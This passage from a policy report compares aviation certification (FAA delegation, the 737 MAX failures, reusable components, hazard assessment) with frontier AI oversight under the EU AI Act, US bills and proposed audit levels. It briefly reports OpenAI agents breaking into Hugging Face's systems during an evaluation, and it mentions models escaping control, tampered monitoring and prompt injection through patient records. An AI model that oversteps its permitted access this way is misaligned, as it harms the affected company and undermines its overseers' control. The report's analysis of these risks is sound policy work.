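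The European Union comes closer to the aviation model because it has a public law with penalties. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, through its AI Office, has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

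The Commission can demand documents under Article 91 of the Act. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, it can request that a developer comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined under Article 101 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the fine in court.

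The Act therefore passes the fourth test, at least for models that the developer still controls. It fails the first, because a developer can release a model without the Commission's approval. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the systemic-risk threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

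On the second test, the Act's requirements are public but general. It requires developers to reduce systemic risks but sets no acceptable level of risk, and a voluntary code of practice adds some detail. This makes it hard to refuse a product, because a Commission official would often have to argue about what adequate mitigation means, whereas an FAA engineer can compare a design with a written rule and an agreed means of compliance.

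### Bills before Congress

The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced on 23 July (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that it drew on a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, with duties that vary by developer size.

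The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce issue an "emergency order" suspending or restricting a frontier model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the order could cover development and internal use as well as deployment. This would give a power like the one Commerce used in June a much firmer legal basis and extend it to unreleased models. But the power resembles the FAA's power to ground an aircraft more than its power to refuse a certificate, because the developer could proceed unless the Secretary intervened.

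Anthropic has shared a draft bill of its own with members of Congress, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises. It would let the government block a model only if all of these conditions held:

- The model could foreseeably kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in the near future.
- The risk comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.
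- The Commerce Department persuades a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

No other federal agency could suspend it. The draft is consistent with Anthropic's June statement, in which the company supported a government power to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process. The draft would also protect Anthropic from another letter like the one it received.

The largest difference from aviation is the burden of proof. A manufacturer must show that its aircraft is safe enough, and if the evidence is inconclusive the aircraft stays on the ground. Under Anthropic's draft, the government must show that the model is dangerous, so the model can be released if the evidence is inconclusive, which may be the usual case with frontier models. But if developers had to prove safety instead, a useful model could stay off the market because nobody has invented the test needed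 to show that it is safe.

Other proposals are stricter. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when an AI system causes certain catastrophic incidents.

None of these proposals was law at the start of December 2026. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that in August one House member was pushing for a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act, with added language on containing AI systems. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that by 1 December the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version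 would override only less stringent state laws, and would add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors.

Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January must start again. In the next Congress, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. That is fewer than the 60 votes usually needed to end debate in the Senate and the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto. A new law would therefore need Republican votes and probably the president's signature.

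### Models beyond an authority's reach

Even a strong national law would leave two large gaps. The first is that it would have limited reach over foreign developers. A country can keep a foreign aircraft out of its airspace, and an airliner that can't land in major markets is hard to sell. But a model can cross borders as an online service or a file. The AI Act applies to foreign companies that offer models in the EU, but it can't stop a company from releasing a model elsewhere. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, and no authority can recall the copies.

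In China, providers of many public generative AI services must undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch, so officials can refuse permission. But the assessment mostly covers prohibited content, and the rules exempt models that companies do not offer to the public in China. No agreement like the one between the FAA and EASA lets one country rely on another's examination of a frontier model.

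The other gap is internal use, because AI developers can use a new model in their own work before any release. An aircraft manufacturer needs the authority's permission to fly even a prototype, and that permission limits how and where the aircraft may fly. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The June export order restricted use inside Anthropic only by barring its foreign employees from the models, so American staff could lawfully have continued using them.

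A model can cause harm before it is released. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). An authority that could act only when a developer asked to release a model would have had no chance to prevent this.

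## Deciding who may examine models on the authority's behalf

An authority that can refuse a product needs people who can judge the evidence, and no aviation authority employs enough of them. GAO's *Aircraft Certification* (2022), a comparison of American and European practice by Congress's audit office, reports that the FAA committed about $261 million to its aircraft certification service in fiscal year 2020 but accepts that it can't do all the certification work itself. The law therefore allows the FAA to use delegated examiners, private individuals or organisations that make compliance findings on its behalf. Most of them work for the manufacturer whose aircraft they examine.

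### Engineers who sign for the regulator

The FAA appoints some examiners individually. A designated engineering representative is an engineer whom the FAA authorises to approve technical data in a named field, such as structures, engines or electronic systems. The representative may be a manufacturer's employee or a consultant. Within the limits of the appointment, the representative can sign a form stating that an analysis or test report complies with particular regulations, and the signature counts as FAA approval of that data. The representative can only recommend approval on matters the FAA has kept for itself. The FAA can end the appointment at any time.

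Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) gives a similar role to a unit inside a company. A 2003 law required the FAA to develop a way of certifying design organisations, and the agency created ODA in 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Delegation of Federal Aviation Administration Certification Authorities to Aviation Manufacturers*. A manufacturer that wants such a unit must name its key members, prove that each is qualified, show how it will protect them from interference by the rest of the company, and write a procedures manual for the FAA to approve. For each new aircraft, the FAA decides which findings to delegate to the unit.

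In 2022, GAO reported that the FAA typically delegated 90% or more of the compliance determinations for large airliners, citing a June 2020 government audit. The percentage does not weight determinations by risk, so the FAA could still keep the most dangerous items. But when a unit member signs a delegated determination, nobody else in the unit or at the FAA reviews it. Before issuing the certificate, the FAA checks that the package is complete and looks at determinations in high-risk areas, but it does not usually re-examine the technical reasoning.

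EASA's design organisation approval has a different legal basis. The European manufacturer makes all the compliance findings in its own name, and EASA approves and oversees the whole design organisation, including the qualifications of its designers. The engineer who demonstrates compliance signs first, then a second engineer who did not work on that system checks the technical basis and signs. EASA's own engineers later re-examine a sample of the high-risk findings. GAO compared the procedures of the two approaches and couldn't tell whether either produces safer aircraft.

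### How the 737 MAX hazard got through

The Boeing 737 MAX's engines differed in size and position from those of earlier 737s. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the handling consistent with the older aircraft, as the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* explains. This software moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. Boeing first designed it for a rare high-speed manoeuvre, then extended it to low speeds and increased how far it could move the tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

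Boeing's hazard assessment rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major, two classes below catastrophic, on the assumption that pilots would notice and correct it within seconds. Indonesian accident investigators later pointed out that, because of this rating, Boeing did not have to do the more detailed failure analysis required for hazardous and catastrophic conditions. MCAS could therefore act on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, bad readings from that sensor activated MCAS soon after take-off. It could push the nose down again each time the pilots corrected the aircraft, and they were also dealing with several other alarms. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The FAA later listed the single sensor, the repeated commands and the extent of MCAS's control over the tail as separate safety issues.

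The FAA asked specialists from NASA and nine other aviation authorities to join its own staff in reviewing the certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes failures by both Boeing and the FAA. Boeing never evaluated MCAS as one complete function in its certification documents and did not consistently update the hazard assessment as the design changed. Because MCAS was removed from the draft flight crew manual, the FAA board responsible for pilot training was not fully aware of it. The FAA office that supervised Boeing had too few specialists, and some of its engineers had little experience of key technologies on the aircraft. Its "inadequate awareness" of MCAS left it unable to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate. The reviewers also heard of undue pressure on the examiners in Boeing's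 ODA unit.

PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) summarised the review as finding that Boeing had withheld key information. The review's covering letter is more guarded and only raises the question of whether poor communication was partly responsible. In September 2020, the House transportation committee went further, describing a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. At least four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of this, and the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. It also cited a 2016 company survey in which 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure. In January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

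This is strong evidence against delegating work to a company and supervising it poorly, but weaker evidence against delegation itself. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that extensive delegation does not compromise safety if the authority stays adequately involved. A separate committee of outside experts credited the existing system with contributing to aviation's safety record and warned against dismantling it, according to FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*. But involvement takes staff time, and the FAA had been planning to be less involved. A month before the agency approved the MAX, three unions representing its certification employees (PASS, NATCA and AFSCME) objected in *Aircraft Certification "Transformation" Pre-Decisional Involvement Report* (2017) to a plan to cut the share of resources spent on direct involvement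 in certification from about 40% to 15%.

### Delegation to Boeing since the crashes

Congress reversed course in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now validate a manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave before it delegates findings on critical design features. It must also approve each member of an ODA unit, which restores some of the direct relationship it has with a designated engineering representative. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical design information. According to GAO, the act also repealed a 2018 requirement that the FAA delegate everything in a unit's manual unless safety or the public interest called for limits. According to the FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*, the agency began requiring companies in September 2022 to investigate every allegation of interference with their delegated employees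 and report the results.

Enforcing the new rules depended on having enough staff. After the act passed, whistleblowers told the Senate Commerce Committee that the FAA's oversight offices remained understaffed and that the risk of undue pressure continued. In October 2024, the Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* that the FAA's processes for finding and resolving Boeing's production problems were not effective.

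Boeing has nonetheless regained the right to issue airworthiness certificates, which the FAA had withdrawn for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. These certificates cover individual aircraft as they leave the factory, and Airways stresses that they are separate from approval of the design. The FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years from June 2025, and from September the agency and the company issued certificates in alternating weeks. Over eight months the FAA saw comparable production quality whether it or Boeing had issued the certificates, so it let Boeing issue them for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026 (FAA (2026)). This evidence comes from the agency that made the decision, but the method is good because it compares the delegate's results with the authority's own.

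### AI evaluators without an authority behind them

This kind of delegation depends on a settled requirement, a supply of qualified people, personal accountability for each signature, full access to the evidence, and an authority able to check the work. Several groups could become examiners for frontier AI. METR, an American non-profit, measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research, based in London, tests models for deception. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body with its own technical staff. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release testing by AISI and its American counterpart found safety problems that developers then fixed.

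These groups have no settled requirement to apply, so an AI evaluator often has to choose the test and decide what result would be worrying. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie. But the law resembles California's SB 53, which leaves developers to design their own risk management practices, as the Carnegie Endowment explains in *Trust but Verify* (2026). Auditors in Illinois will therefore probably spend much of their time checking whether a company kept its commitments, which wouldn't show whether those commitments were adequate.

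Qualified people are scarce, and government, evaluators and AI companies all want to hire the same ones. For example, according to the author notes in *Trust but Verify*, which calls for a stronger assessment ecosystem in California, one contributor has moved to the state's Office of Emergency Services, another to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser to the project, to OpenAI. Such moves spread expertise, and aviation depends on them too, but they also mean that an evaluator may be hoping for a job with the company under examination.

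An AI evaluator's signature also lacks the legal weight of a designated engineer's. Two California bills from 2025, neither of which became law that year, would have created a more formal role. Under SB 813, the state would have designated private organisations to certify AI models, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. That protection would have made certificates valuable to developers, but it would also have given them a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report misconduct. Enrolment would help to identify bad auditors, but it would not establish that the rest were competent.

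Boeing's examiners can see the evidence because they work for Boeing, but that also puts their independence in doubt. AI evaluators, by contrast, are outsiders, and at the end of 2025 most of them had no more access than ordinary users, according to Brundage and colleagues. Those with more got it through confidential contracts that let developers influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

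Embedded evaluators are meant to combine access with independence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed them in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) and committed Anthropic to accepting outside evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could see problems during development, long before a release. But a company that hosts them voluntarily can limit what they see or ask them to leave, and they have no duty to report to an authority that could act on their findings. The American nuclear regulator uses a stronger version of this arrangement by stationing its own inspectors at power plants.

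The AI Act lets the European Commission appoint independent experts. This is closer to aviation's model, since those experts would act for an authority with legal rights of access. In the United States, no federal body has both the power and the staff to appoint private evaluators and check their findings.

### AI Assurance Levels

If outsiders examine developers, readers of their reports need to know how thorough the examination was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this. The cost figures are their own estimates from January 2026 and are very uncertain.

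| Level | Typical length | Access | Rough cost | What the auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through its ordinary interface, some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Intentional concealment, gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings, internal records, staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
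| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models, and authority to examine any process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Tampered monitoring systems, collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus checks on the computing hardware and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

AALs have a similar name to aviation's design assurance levels (DALs), but an AAL describes how closely auditors examined a company and how much they took on trust, while a DAL sets how much evidence a developer must produce. Auditors could therefore conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. The closer equivalent in aviation is EASA's "level of involvement", which is how much of the manufacturer's work the agency decides to verify itself.

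The proposal deals well with one of the problems that affected MCAS. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which auditors are right about the item they examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. For example, a developer may change a model's tools or filters after the audit, or run a riskier version internally. The FAA similarly relied on documents that no longer matched the aircraft. Auditors could easily repeat the mistake in an AAL-1 audit, because they accept most of the company's statements at face value.

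AAL-1 was also the highest level that anyone had reached by January 2026. Brundage and colleagues counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first examples. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 with enough investment, but that the top two levels were not yet feasible. Some of them work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that might carry out such audits, so they know the work well and would also benefit from demand for it.

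### Public or private examiners

Whether these examiners should be public employees is still disputed. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, mostly American, in fields from aviation and medical software to company accounts. Public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where the information was sensitive, verification was expensive, the risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. A concentrated market also favoured public auditing, because there were fewer companies to audit.

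By this reasoning, public bodies or experts they appoint should carry out the most sensitive tests of frontier models, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors could handle governance, most security audits and standardised tests under public supervision. Brundage and colleagues give private auditors a larger role, including deep examination of models, and want a separate body to audit the auditors. They expect government to become directly involved mainly at AAL-4.

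Stein and colleagues describe how existing regimes divide the work but don't measure which divisions produce good audits. Their estimate that a large jurisdiction would need hundreds of public auditors is rough. They counted about 1,800 staff in American aviation certification and adjusted for the size of the AI industry, which was then about $25 billion a year, to get 600 to 900 auditors. The same adjustment gives 100 to 200 when based on medical devices and 1,250 to 2,000 when based on nuclear cybersecurity.

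Their history of how regimes develop is more useful. In several industries, including aviation, public bodies first learned from continued access to companies' information, which let them write more standardised guidance and gradually leave more auditing to private examiners. The United States risks doing this in reverse by turning to private auditors before a public body has learned enough to supervise them. Private evaluators could still do much of the early work if a competent public team repeated some of their tests on the same models and compared the results, much as the FAA did with Boeing's certificates.

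## Finding who answers for the whole system

Examiners can judge only the evidence that someone is required to give them. In aviation, the applicant for the type certificate must provide that evidence and is responsible for the complete design, even though other companies make much of the equipment aboard.

### How responsibility reaches the aircraft manufacturer

Boeing and Airbus hold the certificates for most large airliners. They buy flight computers, displays and radios from a small group of suppliers that includes Honeywell, Collins Aerospace and Thales. The manufacturer divides the aircraft's requirements among its systems, then writes each system's requirements and design assurance level into a supplier's contract. The supplier builds the equipment and sends the plans, test results and lists of known faults that the manufacturer needs to apply for certification.

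A supplier can meet its contract and still deliver dangerous software if the manufacturer asked for the wrong thing. Collins wrote the MCAS software for the 737 MAX to Boeing's specification, and the fatal mistakes were in that specification and the hazard rating it was based on. Boeing had to fix the system before the FAA would let the aircraft fly again.

Manufacturers can insist on seeing a supplier's evidence partly because there are so few manufacturers. A supplier that refused would lose one of its main customers.

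### Approving a component before its use is known

Some components go into many different products, so their makers cannot know every final use. The avionics, process plant and car industries each have a procedure for this, and all three procedures rely on the supplier stating its assumptions in writing.

The FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004) sets out a procedure with five main steps for items such as operating systems, software libraries and communication protocols. The FAA still lists the document as active, although it refers to DO-178B, the older version of the standard.

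1. The supplier goes through the standard's objectives one by one. For each, it claims full, partial or no credit, and states its evidence, its assumptions and the work left for the integrator.
2. The supplier analyses any behaviour of the component that could harm the system around it, such as delayed data or a bad reaction to a hardware fault.
3. The supplier hands over the requirements, source code, test procedures and known problems, or places them in escrow.
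4. The integrator confirms the assumptions and finishes the remaining work, for example by measuring timing and memory use on the real computer.
5. The FAA certifies a product that contains the component, and only then issues a letter accepting the component for reuse.

A supplier cannot claim full credit for an objective if any of the work is left to the integrator, even if the supplier has explained exactly how to do it. If the supplier assumed a particular compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) and the integrator uses another, the integrator loses any credit that depended on the first one. Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005) describes a voice-coding module that the FAA accepted at Level C after certifying a radio containing it on a Boeing 737-800. An integrator who moved the module to different hardware would have to requalify part of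 it. Even on the same hardware, later applicants must show that the component suits their own aircraft or equipment.

IEC 61508 requires a component to come with a safety manual. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022), guidance from an industry group, explains why. The maker of a pressure sensor doesn't know what plant it will go into, and the integrator, who does, needs the manual to learn how the sensor fails. A component without a manual doesn't comply with the standard, even if it has a certificate. The standard doesn't require certificates, and anyone can issue one.

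A certificate can state only the highest safety integrity level (SIL) a component could support. The 61508 Association's *The 61508 Senior Management Hymn sheet* (2023) adds that only the end user can offer "proven in use" as evidence, and only with failure records from the same application. Under that rule, an AI developer could not cite its model's millions of existing users as evidence that the model is safe for a hospital to use.

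The car industry's version is the "safety element out of context", from ISO 26262. The supplier writes down the safety requirements and conditions of use it would expect in a plausible vehicle, and develops the part to meet them. The carmaker then checks those assumptions against the actual vehicle. If they differ, somebody has to change the part, change the vehicle or redo the analysis.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes how hard it is to analyse a component without knowing what system it will go into. One of the three advised on a flat electric motor that a carmaker might fit singly on the rear axle, in pairs on the rear wheels, or in other combinations with the front wheels. Analysing every arrangement took more work than analysing one real design. The paper likens this method to evaluations of frontier models, which also examine a component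 before anyone knows its use. But nobody could list all the uses of a general-purpose model, whereas a motor has only a few possible arrangements.

### What each company in the AI chain can change and see

An AI product can pass through six parties before it affects anyone. The table shows a typical division of roles, although one company often fills several of them.

| Layer | Can change | Can see | Usually can't see |
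|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Computing power, access to its service | Who the customer is, how much computing it uses | What the customer's model is doing |
| Model developer | Training, safeguards, updates, withdrawal | Training records and tests, and users' requests if it hosts the model | The workplace where people use the answers |
| Fine-tuner | Behaviour in a chosen field, sometimes the safeguards | Its own training examples and tests | Most of the original training data |
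| Tool and agent builder | Instructions, tools, permissions, automatic checks | The agent's steps during testing | How the developer trained the model, local conditions |
| Deployer | Who uses the system, what it can reach, when to switch it off | Daily work, complaints, local incidents | Most of the testing by earlier companies |
| User | The request, and whether to accept the answer | The answer and the case at hand | Almost everything else |

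*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) calls the limit of what each company can see of its supply chain the "accountability horizon". A company generally knows the companies it deals with directly and perhaps the ones they deal with, but little beyond that. The paper identifies four features of these chains: several interdependent companies share the work, the companies and the data passing between them keep changing, the largest providers operate at many stages, and the chains increasingly depend on those few providers.

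One paper concludes that risk assessment requires knowledge of both how developers built a model and where people will use it, and that in many cases no company has enough of both. The paper is a conceptual argument supported by examples, so it doesn't measure how often this happens. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the evidence on which companies depend on which as still underdeveloped.

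Greater openness would solve only part of the problem. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a business using AI may not know about a risk that arose earlier in the chain. A supplier may keep the information confidential, or may not know that it created the risk. The risk may also come from an interaction between two suppliers' products, and may not appear until the business uses them together. Aviation deals with such interactions by requiring the integrator to test the assembled system.

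Boeing also has the bargaining power to make a supplier's evidence a condition of the sale. A small company that builds a product on a leading model has much less power, because it depends far more on the developer than the developer depends on it. Cobbe and colleagues describe providers that offer take-it-or-leave-it contracts, disclaim responsibility for what happens through their services, and reserve the right to change or withdraw those services. A customer in that position can't demand source code and test procedures, and the provider may change the component after the customer has tested it.

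### How engineers described their own responsibility

*Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) draws on interviews with 27 people who build AI systems. Widder and Nafus recruited them through public email addresses, existing contacts, paid services and referrals from earlier participants. The sample covered four continents and included employees of eight companies, four researchers from three universities, and seven contributors to open-source projects. Most interviews lasted about an hour. Widder and Nafus wrote notes after the interviews and met weekly to discuss themes.

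Participants generally acknowledged that AI could cause harm, but they thought preventing it was somebody else's job. Those who made general tools assigned responsibility to the people who would apply them. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making machinery whose customer's pipes end up as gun barrels. An engineer who assembled translation software from existing parts said he was not fully responsible for the framework he had used, and that final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. The technical lead of a virtual-reality company, who was much closer to the customer, was glad that programme managers dealt with clients for him. He also worried about depending on Facebook's hardware and platform because he did not trust the company.

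Widder and Nafus blame modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts that programmers can work on without understanding the rest. It makes large projects manageable, but it also encourages engineers to treat the consequences as outside their responsibility. There were exceptions, such as a team that removed tools that would have made it easy to turn face-detection software into software that identifies people.

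A sample recruited this way cannot show how common these attitudes are, and the interviews took place before ChatGPT was released. Engineers at an avionics supplier might also say that the aircraft manufacturer has final responsibility, and they would be right. Passing responsibility along is much less dangerous when the last company in the chain must accept it and has the evidence to do so. The interviews suggest that AI engineers divide work in the same way but cannot count on there being such a company.

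Widder and Nafus discuss three remedies. The closest to aviation is to strengthen the connections between companies. Customers would ask suppliers for documentation about a model and its training data, and contracts would require it. Another is to keep the modules but let each company add what it knows to a document passed along with the model. The most radical is to give up general-purpose modules and build each system with the people it will affect, which would rule out frontier models as they exist now.

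### The case for treating developers as integrators

Optimists can reasonably argue that the long chain doesn't describe frontier AI well. Very few companies can train the most capable models, and they often sell the finished product too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each train models, add safeguards, build assistants and coding agents, and host them for customers. When someone uses one of those products, a single company controls most of what the table above lists. It can monitor requests, correct a fault for everyone at once and cut off a customer, which is more control than an aircraft manufacturer has after delivery.

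An authority could therefore hold the developer responsible for its own products, much as an airframe maker is, and require it to supply a safety manual to companies that build on its models. The industry's concentration would help, because a few well-funded developers could do work that thousands of small customers could not.

Skeptics can reply that a company may be able to answer for a product without being obliged to. More importantly, the concentration applies mainly to closed models, which customers reach through the developer's service. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further and remove its safeguards, and the original developer may never learn that the modified version exists.

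Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. That estimate is more than a year old and is based on benchmark scores, which may overstate the ability of a model trained with those tests in mind. Still, if an authority spent six months examining a closed model, an open-weight model of similar ability might be released in the meantime. Customers could then use that model to get around a refusal, without breaking into anything or copying anything illegally.

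An authority could still regulate the original developers. Training a large model takes so much computing power that its developer is usually easy to identify, and the authority could require approval before the weights are published. The developer would have to show that the model was safe enough even after foreseeable modifications, since other people could remove its safeguards. That is a much harder test than closed models face, and a capable developer in one permissive country could still publish weights without passing it.

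### How the EU divides the duties

The AI Act separates the provider of a general-purpose model from the provider of an AI system that contains it. The model provider must give system builders enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits. Providers of open-source models that meet the Act's conditions are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. A company that sells a high-risk system must manage its risks, test it and document it. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep logs. The duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect.

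Under Article 25, responsibility can also move to another company, which becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. Cobbe and colleagues criticised the proposed version of this rule because it could hold a customer responsible for training and testing it had never controlled, while the company that did control them had no obligations. The final Act improves on this by giving model providers duties of their own and requiring the original system provider to cooperate. But that provider can avoid handing over its documentation by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

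Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a model provider itself if the modification uses more than one-third of the computing operations used to train the original. Its duties then cover the modification, but the company also takes on the systemic-risk duties if the original has systemic risk. If the company doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the limit is one-third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and one-third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

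Ordinary fine-tuning comes nowhere near the limit. A common approximation for training compute is:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of one. Suppose the developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning normally leaves the number of weights the same, so a company would need to fine-tune on more than 5 trillion tokens to pass one-third. A 100-million-token collection of clinical notes would be 50,000 times too small.

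The test is easy to apply and spares small businesses from duties meant for large developers. But it measures the effort behind a change rather than its effect, and a short round of training can weaken a model's refusals. In aviation, anyone who wants to make a major change to another company's aircraft design, meaning one that could appreciably affect its airworthiness, needs a supplemental type certificate and is responsible for the change, however little effort it took.

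### A hospital agent and its assumptions of use

Suppose a company fine-tunes an open-weight model on clinical notes. A second company uses it to build an agent that reads a patient's record and drafts a discharge letter, including the list of medicines. A hospital runs the agent on its own servers, and a doctor approves each letter. If the model's developer wrote a safety manual for this use, it would need to state assumptions like these.

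| Assumption of use | Could the hospital check it? | How, or why not |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs the exact model version that the tests covered | Yes | Compare a digital fingerprint of the files |
| The agent can read records and save drafts, but can't prescribe or send letters | Yes | Enforce the limits in the hospital's own systems and try to break them |
| Patients and notes resemble those in the tests | Partly | The hospital knows its patients but needs a detailed description of the test cases |
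| Fine-tuning has not damaged the behaviour the developer tested | Partly | Rerun the developer's tests, if the developer supplies them |
| Doctors read each draft carefully enough to catch errors | Partly | Logs show approvals; a trial with planted errors would show how many doctors catch |
| Any second model that checks the drafts does not share the first one's weaknesses | Seldom | The two may share training data that neither developer discloses |
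| No text in a record can trick the agent into following hidden instructions | No | Tests can find some attacks but cannot rule out the rest |

The hospital can check the assumptions about its own computers and staff fairly well, but it has much more trouble checking those about the model. McDermid and colleagues warn that two models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations, so a second model used to check the first may miss its mistakes. The maker of a pressure sensor could supply the missing knowledge in the manual, but the model developer may not have it either, because nobody knows every circumstance in which the model would omit a medicine.

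Open weights let the hospital keep the same version for years and test it as much as it likes, whereas the provider of a hosted model might replace or retire it. But the hospital may have nobody to ask when a test fails. In the EU, the agent builder would be the provider of the system, which would probably count as high-risk because it helps doctors decide on treatment. The fine-tuner would fall far below the compute limit. The original developer would owe the builder no documentation under the general-purpose model rules if its licence qualified for the exemption and the model had no systemic risk. Article 25 separately calls for a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, including those of open general-purpose models, but it's hard to see how that would work with a developer whose files the builder downloaded.

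McDermid and colleagues propose a modular safety case that would at least show where evidence is missing. One module covers the general-purpose model, another its adaptation to a specific purpose, and a third the complete system in its setting. A further argument covers ethical questions such as fairness and whether the benefits justify the risks. The agent builder is the best candidate to assemble these modules for the hospital, since it chose the model and designed the checks. It would need the companies before it to supply their parts.

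Even a complete safety manual would work only for people who want to follow it. The hospital has reason to respect the manual's limits, but someone who downloads the same model to attack a computer network does not. For that kind of harm, the developer cannot leave the remaining safety work to an integrator and has to show that the model is acceptable even when a user deliberately violates every assumption in the manual.

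## Defining the system's function and its worst failures

A component maker can list assumptions of use only when somebody has said what the component is for. Aircraft engineers settle this early, in a functional hazard assessment, where they list functions, failure conditions and severities before anyone writes code. At this stage they consider only the effect of a failure, not its cause.

### An attitude display, step by step

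Attitude is the angle of an aircraft's nose and wings relative to the horizon. In cloud or darkness, pilots can't see the horizon and their sense of balance is unreliable, so they rely on a display. Suppose an airliner has a primary attitude display for each pilot and a small standby instrument that both can see.

The function is to show the pilots the aircraft's true pitch and roll. If a display goes blank, the pilot will notice and can look at another one. A display can also show the wrong pitch or roll while appearing to work, and a pilot who follows it could roll the aircraft into a dive. Engineers consider these failures for each combination of displays. The table takes its severities from the FAA's *AC 25-11B* (2014), guidance on cockpit displays, and adds the matching probability target and design assurance level (DAL).

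| Failure condition | Severity | Target per flight hour, on the order of | DAL of software that could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standby display misleads | Major | 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Both primary displays go blank | Major or hazardous, depending on the design | 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁷, or less | C or B |
| One primary display misleads | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Both primary displays mislead | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
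| One primary display misleads and the standby fails | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| All displays go blank | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

If the standby display also fails, a misleading primary display becomes catastrophic, because the pilots may be unable to tell which display is right. The table also affects the design. If both primary displays run the same program, one mistake in it could make both wrong, so that program has to meet Level A.

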